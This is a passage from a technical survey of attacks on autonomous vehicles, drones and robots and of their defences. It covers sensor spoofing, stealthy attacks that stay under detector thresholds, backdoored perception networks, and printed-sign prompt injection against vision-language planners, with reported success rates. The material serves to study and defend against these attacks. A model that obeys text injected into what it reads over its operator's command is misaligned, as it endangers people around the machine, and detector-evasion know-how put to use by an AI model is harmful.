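6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

An attack's feasibility can change overnight when somebody publishes a new method or tool, so it should not be treated as a frequency. For example, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that nobody had demonstrated a lidar attack on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h before their own tests at 60 km/h. An analyst who had rated such attacks as barely feasible would have had to revise the rating, perhaps for cars already on the road.

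### Routes into the machine

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach a receiver. Jamming drowns them out, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make the receiver calculate a false position. IATA considers spoofing the greater risk because crews notice a lost signal at once but may get no warning of a false one. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. In the meantime, an airline crew can use radio beacons or ask air traffic control for directions, but a small drone may have neither option.

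The pilots' federation IFALPA warns in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) that interference also affects aircraft systems that nobody had recognised as dependent on satellites. A threat analysis that leaves out any of these systems will miss some of the damage.

The number of attacks is also uncertain. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, gives EASA's count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times as frequent as reported, which would mean about 300,000 incidents.

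On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot about 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and hurt nobody, but Latvia's defence minister resigned. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this statement the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. However, it comes from one side in a war and is not supported by published flight data.

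The problem continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, reported that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November. Knowing that a drone strayed is not enough to determine whether spoofing, jamming or a fault sent it off course.

Lidar spoofing uses a laser to overwrite the sensor's measurements, which can create objects that don't exist or hide real ones. Sato and colleagues hid objects from a vehicle driving at 60 km/h in at least 96% of attempts, and the effect lasted until the vehicle was within its braking distance of 20 metres. In a separate test, a car controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware failed to detect an SUV-sized dummy and crashed into it.

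False lidar data can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes road tests in which three popular positioning methods were all wrong by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. An earlier analysis it cites found that an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, may be enough to make a vehicle leave its lane.

A successful attack on one sensor does not always cause an accident. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces the steps between the two. Hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the software relies more on the lidar than on its other sensors and the attack continues with little interruption while the car is close to the object.

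Sound can interfere with a drone's gyroscope, which measures how fast the drone rotates. Bulusu describes an attack in which a single tone makes the tiny vibrating structure inside the sensor resonate. The gyroscope then registers rotation that isn't happening, and the drone loses balance while correcting for it. As with false satellite signals and laser pulses, the attacker doesn't have to break into any software.

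Other attacks use the machine's communications. A standard message on a car's CAN bus identifies the kind of data it contains but doesn't prove who sent it, so a unit that accepts braking commands will also accept forged ones. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Aviation has a similar weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that text messages between pilots and controllers can be forged because their authentication is weak. For example, an attacker could send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. An uncrewed aircraft that obeyed such messages automatically would have no pilot to question them.

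In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine messages and sends them again later, so they look realistic. The Stuxnet malware played recorded normal readings to the plant's monitoring systems while it changed the speed of the centrifuges.

An attacker who alters the firmware, the software built into a device, can change the controller itself or switch off its alarms. Bulusu also describes attacks that briefly disturb a chip's voltage or clock, making it skip instructions, including safety checks. These attacks can be so short and irregular that statistical detectors misclassify them as ordinary disturbances.

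### The limits of residual tests

Many of these attacks have the same mathematical form. The measurement equation from the first section gains one term:

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)) + a(k)

Here a(k) is the error that the attacker adds at step k. Murguia and Ruths use the same kind of term for sensor faults. The size of a fault does not depend on the alarm threshold, but an attacker can choose each a(k) to keep the residual below it.

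Suppose a drone's estimator corrects its predicted position by 0.2 times the residual, and an alarm sounds if the residual exceeds 0.5 metres. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that there is no noise, the drone stays at position 0, and each prediction equals the previous estimate. The attacker keeps every false reading 0.5 metres ahead of the prediction (all values in metres):

| Step | Prediction | False reading | Residual | New estimate |
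|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

The estimate moves by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 metres per step, and the alarm never sounds. At ten readings a second, the error reaches 10 metres in ten seconds. A drone trying to hold its position would fly about 10 metres the other way to correct for a movement that never happened.

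The test still slows the attacker. Adding 10 metres at once would set off the alarm, so the attack needs at least 100 steps, which gives other checks time to work. A lower threshold would slow the attack further but cause more false alarms. A smaller gain would also slow it, but the estimator would take longer to correct its errors.

How far the total error can grow depends on the machine. If F is the factor by which an existing error multiplies from one step to the next when nothing corrects it, the largest error under this attack follows the rule:

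e(k+1) = F × e(k) + 0.1

For a position, F is 1 because an error of one metre stays one metre, so errors add up without limit. If F is 0.9, as it might be for a temperature that settles by itself, the total error never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 degree. If F is 1.2, the total error is about 18.7 after 20 steps, compared with 2 when F is 1.

The attacker in this example needs to know the prediction at every step. With real noise, the attacker also needs to know the true reading to cancel the noise and stay exactly at the threshold. An attacker who cannot do this has to keep a margin below the threshold. If the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a margin of three standard deviations leaves 0.2 metres for the attack, and the drift falls to 0.04 metres per step.

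A test that remembers earlier readings restricts even the all-knowing attacker. Murguia and Ruths study the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − b)

Here z(k) is the squared residual divided by its normal variance, so it averages 1 for a healthy sensor, and b is a constant slightly above that average. The sum stays low for a healthy sensor and crosses an alarm threshold if the residuals stay too large. With b = 1.44 and the same noise, the attacker can sustain a residual of only 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.12 metres. This reduces the drift to 0.024 metres per step, about a quarter of the original.

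The benefit depends on the settings. In the simulated chemical reactor that Murguia and Ruths used, the limit on the error was only 1.28 times as high with a single-reading test as with CUSUM. Another advantage of CUSUM is that the attacker must know the current value of the sum, which depends on every reading since the last reset.

Both tests use only the size of the residuals. *When Stealth Requires Memory* distinguishes such tests from those that also use signs and patterns over time. In the example above, every residual is positive. A healthy sensor has only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing 20 positive residuals in a row, so a sign test could detect the attack within two seconds. An attacker can balance the signs by mixing large positive residuals with small negative ones, but this slows the drift.

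*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that an attack that never triggers the detector also removes the false alarms that noise normally causes, and an operator might notice their absence. The drone in the section on hardware faults had about 97 false alarms an hour, so an hour without any would be suspicious. A more careful attacker would let the usual number of alarms through.

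### Defences and their limits

Message authentication protects against forged messages. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. A forger without the key can only guess the code, and the counter lets the receiver detect replayed messages. A classic CAN message has room for only eight bytes of data, so carmakers may have to shorten the code. With a 24-bit code, each guess has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right.

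Authentication proves where a message came from but doesn't prove that its content is true. If an attacker uses a laser to make a lidar measure a false distance, the lidar will send that distance in a correctly authenticated message. An attacker who has taken over a control unit can use its key to authenticate false messages. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated navigation messages since July 2025, but an attacker can still shift the position a receiver calculates by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay.

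Other defences check whether a reading is physically plausible. Nagata and colleagues compare the movement that a vehicle calculates from its lidar with the movement that its inertial sensors or wheels report, since a laser does not affect these. They combine the differences in direction and speed into one score:

D = w₁ × (direction error) + w₂ × (speed error)

If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends, then restarts lidar positioning from its new location. The method detected spoofing with more than 90% accuracy and needed no extra hardware.

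That accuracy may not be enough for continuous use. If a vehicle made ten checks a second and 1% of them were false alarms, it would have 360 false alarms an hour. Inertial navigation also becomes unreliable quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Half a metre is more than the 0.29 metres that may take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, so the vehicle has to use those seconds to slow down and stop. An attacker who can also disturb the inertial sensors, for instance with sound, may be able to make both sources show the same false movement.

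An active challenge tests whether a sensor responds to something the attacker could not have predicted. A radar can skip pulses at random moments, and any echo that arrives during the silence must come from another source. A drone can also add small random movements to its commands and check that its sensors register them. A replayed recording fails this test because it contains the effects of different movements. The extra movements make control slightly less accurate, however. The check also does not detect an attacker who adds a false offset to genuine readings, because those readings still contain the response to the challenge.

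Hardware fingerprints identify a sender by physical traits that are hard to copy. For example, each control unit's clock runs slightly fast or slow, and its voltage has a distinctive pattern. Software that learns these traits can detect when a braking command comes from the entertainment unit. However, the traits change with temperature and age, and an attacker who controls the genuine unit can send messages with the correct fingerprint.

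Some lidars mark their laser pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. The feature was originally meant to keep nearby lidars from disturbing one another, but it also defended well against earlier spoofing methods. Sato and colleagues attacked lidars with this feature and still removed at least 96% of the measurement points within the attacked area. They explain that manufacturers cannot simply use a more complex mark because it would take more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and the power spent on it would reduce the lidar's range.

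Bulusu concludes that no single defense is sufficient. For example, software that prevents tampering with a program does not protect against a false laser signal, and a check that compares sensors can miss an attacker who changes how the machine moves.

### Recovering the state from corrupted sensors

Secure state estimation lets a machine calculate its true state even if an attacker corrupts some of its sensors, so the machine does not have to block every attack. The method requires a limit, s, on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt, but the machine does not need to know which ones.

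A state is observable if sensor readings collected over time are enough to determine it. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the condition for recovering the state exactly from noiseless readings when up to s sensors are attacked: the state must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

To see why the number is 2s, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves only readings that fit both a height of 60 metres and one of 75. The drone is at 60 metres, and the attacker makes half of the set report 75. Then s sensors indicate 60, s indicate 75, and the rest fit both heights. The readings would be the same if the drone were at 75 metres and the attacker had made the other half report 60, so no software could determine the true height from them.

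If the condition holds, the software can look for a state that fits all but s of the p sensors. The true state always does. If another state also did, both would fit at least p − 2s of the same sensors. Any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

For sensors that all measure height directly, the condition means that healthy sensors must outnumber corrupted ones. The table assumes that the true height is 60 metres and that the attacker makes the corrupted sensors agree on 75:

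| Sensors | Corrupted | Readings | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60, 60, 75 | 60, correct |
| 3 | 2 | 60, 75, 75 | 75, wrong |
| 5 | 2 | 60, 60, 60, 75, 75 | 60, correct |
| 5 | 3 | 60, 60, 75, 75, 75 | 75, wrong |

This agrees with *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), which shows that correct recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it, because a single healthy sensor is enough to cause a disagreement. With three sensors, the drone can detect an attack on up to two of them, and with five, an attack on up to four, but it then can't tell which sensors are correct.

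Noise makes exact recovery impossible, but when one of three sensors is corrupted, the median stays within the range of the two healthy readings, whatever value the corrupted sensor gives.

When sensors measure different things, their number alone may not show how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and three speed sensors. Speed sensors show how far the robot has moved but not where it started, so removing both position sensors makes its position unobservable. The robot therefore can't recover from even one corrupted sensor, although it has five. Checking the condition also becomes laborious for large systems. With 20 sensors of which five may be corrupted, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten to remove.

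The limit s must be based on which sensors an attacker can reach, not on how often sensors break. Five satellite receivers on one drone protect well against broken receivers, but one transmitter can spoof all five. An attacker would need several methods at once to mislead a drone that uses a satellite receiver, a barometer and a downward-facing lidar.

### Agreement among several machines

Secure state estimation assumes that one trusted computer receives all the readings. When several computers or drones exchange information, a compromised one can also cause the Byzantine faults described earlier by sending its partners conflicting messages. In the early 1980s, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that without digital signatures, agreement despite f compromised participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total.

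Three drones show why. Drone A sends a command to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. Suppose B has received "climb" from A, while C reports having received "descend". There are two possible explanations:

- A is loyal and sent "climb" to both, and C is lying.
- A is the traitor and sent "climb" to B and "descend" to C, and C is telling the truth.

B cannot tell these cases apart, so it must climb because A might be loyal. By the same reasoning, C must descend if it received "descend". If A is the traitor, the two loyal drones therefore do opposite things. With a fourth drone, each recipient can take a majority of three reports. If A is loyal, at most one report is false. If A is the traitor, the other three drones report honestly to one another, so they all have the same three values and make the same choice.

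| Participants | Corrupted sensors a trusted computer can overrule | Traitors the group can tolerate without signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

Digital signatures make the problem easier because C can no longer misreport what A sent. Three drones can then cope with one traitor. But if A is the traitor and sends everyone the same harmful command, the others will still agree on it. The proof applies only when messages arrive within a known time, so an attacker who jams the radio link can prevent agreement without forging anything.

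Drone teams often use simpler methods, in which each drone repeatedly adjusts its value towards those of its neighbours. Bagchi and colleagues note that such teams cope well with the loss of a drone, because they have no central controller that could fail, but that an attack on one drone can affect the whole team. For example, if a compromised drone keeps reporting an altitude of 100 metres, the others gradually move to 100 metres too, wherever they started. Each drone can reduce this risk by ignoring the highest and lowest values it receives, if it has enough neighbours.

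Chaterji and colleagues warn that attackers may strike many members of a group at once, and that each member has only local information to identify the attackers. Teams of identical drones are especially vulnerable because a flaw that lets an attacker take over one drone probably exists in all of them. A team of seven drones can tolerate two compromised members, but a single flaw in their shared radio software could let an attacker take over all seven.

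## Attacks on learned perception and instruction-following models

A whole fleet can also share a weakness in its neural network, which an attacker can exploit just by changing what the cameras see. When someone puts a misleading sticker on a road sign, the camera records the sticker accurately, but the network misinterprets the image.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a learned model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way to make one. In the notation of Bagchi and colleagues, it is:

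x' = x + η sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel brightnesses, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇J measures how fast J rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of each value and changes every pixel by the same small amount η, in whichever direction raises J.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results and answers "stop sign" if the sum is above zero. If the image does show a stop sign, J rises as the sum falls. The attacker therefore darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Here are four pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and η = 0.1:

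| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution | New brightness | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.07 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| Sum | | | 0.05 | | −0.05 |

The sum drops below zero, so the classifier no longer recognises the sign. With only four pixels, the change has to be large enough to see. Larger images need smaller changes because the sum shifts by η × m × n, where η is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. A change of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, is too small for a person to notice, but with 10,000 pixels and an average weight size of 0.01, it shifts the sum by about 0.39.

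Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same magnitude, it typically shifts the sum by η × m × √n, or 0.0039, a hundredth as much. A camera system that handles random noise well may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with η = 0.25. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged this explanation, finding that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Another possible explanation is that networks rely on patterns that people don't perceive.

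Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model and find an image that fools it, which may also fool the target. Another option is to query the target repeatedly and use its outputs to work out which changes to the image help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

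### Poisoned training data

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning distinguishes evasion, which targets a trained model's inputs, from poisoning, which happens during training. The distinction matters for defence because inspecting a road sign won't reveal that somebody tampered with the training images.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to the finished model | Wrong answers on altered inputs |
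| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Worse answers on all inputs |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later inputs | Wrong answers whenever a trigger appears |

An attacker might plant a backdoor by adding a small yellow square to some training images of stop signs and labelling them as speed limit signs. The network learns to associate the square with speed limit signs. It still recognises ordinary stop signs, so a normal test doesn't reveal the backdoor, but anyone who later sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign can trigger the error. The backdoor is what Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious development fault, and it stays dormant until the trigger appears.

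Attackers who cannot change the labels, for example because the carmaker's staff add them, can still plant a backdoor by altering only the images, although they usually have to alter more images. Networks that use other sensors can be backdoored too. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* cites work in which researchers planted a backdoor in a network that detects objects with lidar.

Poisoning can also target attack detectors. Some industrial plants regularly retrain these detectors on new sensor data to account for gradual changes in the equipment. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal.

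Availability poisoning is relatively easy to notice because the model's overall accuracy drops. To find a backdoor, developers can look for training images that the network processes unusually, or search for a small pattern that reliably changes its answers. Looking for unusual images works best when the attacker has poisoned much of the data, so a careful attacker poisons fewer images and accepts a less reliable backdoor. Developers can also control who may add data and record where each image came from, which protects better against outsiders than against a dishonest supplier.

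### From pixels to printed signs

Pixel-level changes are difficult to make on a road because the attacker doesn't control the camera. The camera records a printed pattern from changing distances and angles, in changing light, through a lens that blurs it.

Distance alone removes much of the pattern. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans 75 pixels in a camera image at 10 metres, it spans only 15 at 50 metres, and a 5-centimetre detail shrinks from five pixels to one. A finely printed pattern that works at 10 metres may have disappeared at 50, where the car first recognises the sign.

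Attackers therefore optimise a pattern for many views at once. They simulate the sign at random distances, angles and brightness levels, calculate the loss J for each view, and adjust the pattern to raise the average loss. This method, called expectation over transformation, makes the pattern somewhat less effective in any single view but more reliable across all of them.

Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to design black and white stickers that made a network misread real road signs. Their well-known experiment tested the network alone, not a whole car. In figures that Wang and colleagues later collected, the attack's reported success rate was 63.5% against the kind of model used to design it and 18.9% against other models.

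### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US, and set up stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park.

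The team rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, including the 2018 stickers, and designed each on two publicly available networks. Not every car recognised both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The team drove each combination three times at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Despite the low overall rate, owners of the vulnerable model would face an attack that worked in three out of three runs.

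Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car register a sign that isn't there only has to succeed once.

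Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds independently each time with probability p. Hiding the sign then works with probability p¹⁰, and creating a false one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰:

| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

Successive camera images resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent, and hiding a sign is easier than this table suggests. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, because a single misreading stays in memory until the car passes the spot.

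Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because all of them failed on the one car without it, and the two that succeeded were against a car that had it. The attacks probably also failed because the cars' networks differ from the public ones, so an attacker who obtained a car's software might do much better.

### Complete driving systems

Several other parts of a driving system can keep a camera error from affecting how the car drives. Tracking software can bridge a few images in which the detector missed a pedestrian, and lidar may still show an obstacle that the camera has lost. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still leave a full driving system unaffected.

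Their own test vehicles were small research cars with no such protection. The cars steered by a single camera at walking pace, and false lane lines from a projector made them steer well off course.

Later stages can also make an error worse. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that shifts the apparent position of another car in only a few images. The tracking software then follows a false path and may continue to after the attack ends. *AD²* (2026) points out that feedback can amplify errors too, because each steering error changes what the camera records next.

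These effects may matter more in end-to-end driving systems, which have fewer separate stages where an error might stop. Recent tests give a mixed picture:

- In simulated drives, *Off the Rails* (2026) caused collisions in 38.4% of cases by changing the pixels of each image, but in only 13.6% with a fixed patch that had to work in every scene.
- *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia that reasons in words before it acts. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of simulated drives with the older version and 48% with the newer one.
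- *Beyond Crash* (2026) used changing patterns on a phone screen to steer a physical test vehicle through a sequence of manoeuvres, such as left, straight and right. The vehicle completed the whole sequence in both places where the researchers tried it.
- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car in printed camouflage, which fooled detection networks 66% to 73% of the time. The rate was lower than in simulation, partly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

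The first two results come from simulators, and the last concerns networks tested in isolation. None of the four shows how often an attack would succeed against a commercial robotaxi, which has several kinds of sensors and may have independent emergency braking. They do show that an attack is weaker when its pattern is printed than when it changes pixels directly, but that it can still do harm.

### Text that a robot takes for an instruction

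Some robots and experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a written task and responds in words, such as a plan for a robot arm. These models can handle situations that nobody programmed, partly because they can read signs and labels. But the model receives any text in the scene along with the operator's command, and it may follow that text instead. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

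Prompt injection differs from an attack that makes a model misread a stop sign, because the model may read the text correctly and detect the danger, yet still act on the text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a small robotic vehicle behind an obstacle and added a printed sign telling it to go on. The language model identified that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

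The method searches for effective wording and visual features, such as colour and size. It tests candidates on many images of the same kind of scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see. Wording mattered most, but appearance also helped. In simulated drone landings controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, optimised wording in plain black and white succeeded in 25.5% of cases. Optimising the appearance as well raised this to 72.75%.

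In the tests with the real vehicle, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed for about 4% of photographs without a sign and 88% to 93% of those with one. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to between 42% and 54%. These are rates of wrong decisions about photographs, not of collisions. In a separate simulation of complete flights, a drone that had always picked the safer of two roofs landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs after the researchers added a sign there.

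Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used simpler attacks without optimisation. They put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the scene, and asked three models for a plan. They tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting over 5,670 trials. The greeting never caused the errors the attacks aimed for.

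Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes posing as official orders or safety notices were the most effective. Notes that tried to replace the sorting rule succeeded only when the operator's command contained a rule, so more detailed instructions don't necessarily make a robot safer.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly the probability that the model mentions the note multiplied by the probability that it then complies:

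| Model | Mentions the note | Complies if it mentions it | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had similar overall rates because Gemini mentioned the notes more often but also rejected more of them. A robot that has to read labels for its work can't ignore text, so the second column of percentages matters more for it than the first.

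All three models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Newer models may behave differently, but greater ability doesn't reliably protect a model from attack. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models for wearable devices and found that larger ones were generally easier to mislead with text in the scene.

Text can do harm even when it gives no instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 models in which misleading words on objects reduced accuracy by 26% on average. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a model reason for too long. The answer may be correct but arrive too late, the same kind of soft failure that an overloaded processor causes.

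Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. They instructed the model to ignore text in the scene, asked the same model in a separate query to check the plan against the original command, or covered all detected text before the model saw the image. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
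| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering text works only if the software finds all of it. Attackers can't avoid detection by making the words tiny, because the model has to read them too. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that attacks with very small letters almost never worked, and that heavy blur and similar damage reduced success by 34% to 96%. But Samarakoon and colleagues didn't test their defences against notes optimised to defeat them, so the zeros apply only to these 20 notes.

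Covering text would also stop a robot from reading medicine labels or shelf numbers. A self-driving car has to obey a handwritten detour sign or a road worker holding a board, and it has no way to authenticate either. Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot should instead judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. For example, a car could reasonably follow a sign onto another street, but it should never follow one into an obstacle that its sensors can see.

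### Defences that survived adaptive attacks

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but most failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. NIST cites one study in which such attacks defeated 10 detection methods and another in which they defeated 13 defences.

A common mistake in designing a defence is to hide the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the formula doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The defence looks perfect in a test that uses only this formula, but the network is about as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then make the changes large enough to survive it.

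**Adversarial training** adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In the version by Goodfellow and his co-authors, the network learns to reduce the average cost of the normal image and the altered one:

½ J(x) + ½ J(x')

This reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Bagchi and colleagues point out that images altered with this one-step method can contain hints about the correct label, and a network trained on them may learn to use those hints instead of becoming more robust. It then does well against the one-step attack but can fail against an attack that takes many smaller steps. Developers now usually train with multi-step attacks, which takes much more computing.

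Adversarial training assumes that attackers will stay within the limits used in training, such as a maximum change per pixel. Progress has been slow even within those limits. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. Ordinary networks classify nearly all of these pictures correctly without an attack. Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another. In *Off the Rails*, the driving model that best resisted printed patches was highly vulnerable to pixel-level changes.

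**Randomised smoothing** gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on known attacks. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the network's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct answer appears with probability p, then with two possible answers no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d can reduce the probability of the correct answer to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This bound falls to one half, where the majority could change, when d equals R. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With the same σ and p = 0.6, R is about 0.13.

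The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In an image with 10,000 pixels, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 0.0116 in every pixel, or three of the 255 brightness steps. Turning two pixels from black to white gives a distance of √2, or 1.41, which exceeds the radius. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes across the whole image but not a sticker on a sign.

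It also takes a lot of computation, because p has to be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993. With that many copies per image, a camera that takes 30 images a second would need 30,000 network runs a second. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues improved the results by using a second network to remove the noise before classification. They could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 71% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

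**Cross-checks between sensors** don't require the network to be robust. If a patch hides a parked car from the camera, the lidar should still detect it. This works only if the attacker can't mislead both sensors in the same way. Accuracy also depends on the sensors and the attack, so results from comparing lidar with inertial sensors, for example, don't show how well a cross-check would detect patches.

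Attackers have also adapted to these checks. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* describes a specially shaped physical object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. In another attack, researchers manipulated only the lidar, so that its data dominated when the software merged data from the two sensors. Keeping a separate result for each sensor would at least reveal that they disagree.

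A second sensor also can't check every kind of information. Lidar can confirm that a board stands beside the road, but it usually can't read the words on it. A car could check a suspicious speed limit against its map, but the map will be wrong if road workers put up the sign that morning.

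## Unfamiliar surroundings: detection and safe response

Road workers can unintentionally mislead a self-driving car by closing a lane that was open the day before. Even if every part is working, the car may drive into the closed lane because its designers never prepared it for that arrangement of cones.

### How a machine fails without a fault

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for such cases, traces them along a chain of cause and effect. The table applies ISO's steps to a car that comes to a flooded road:

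| Step | At the flooded road |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Deep water covers the lane |
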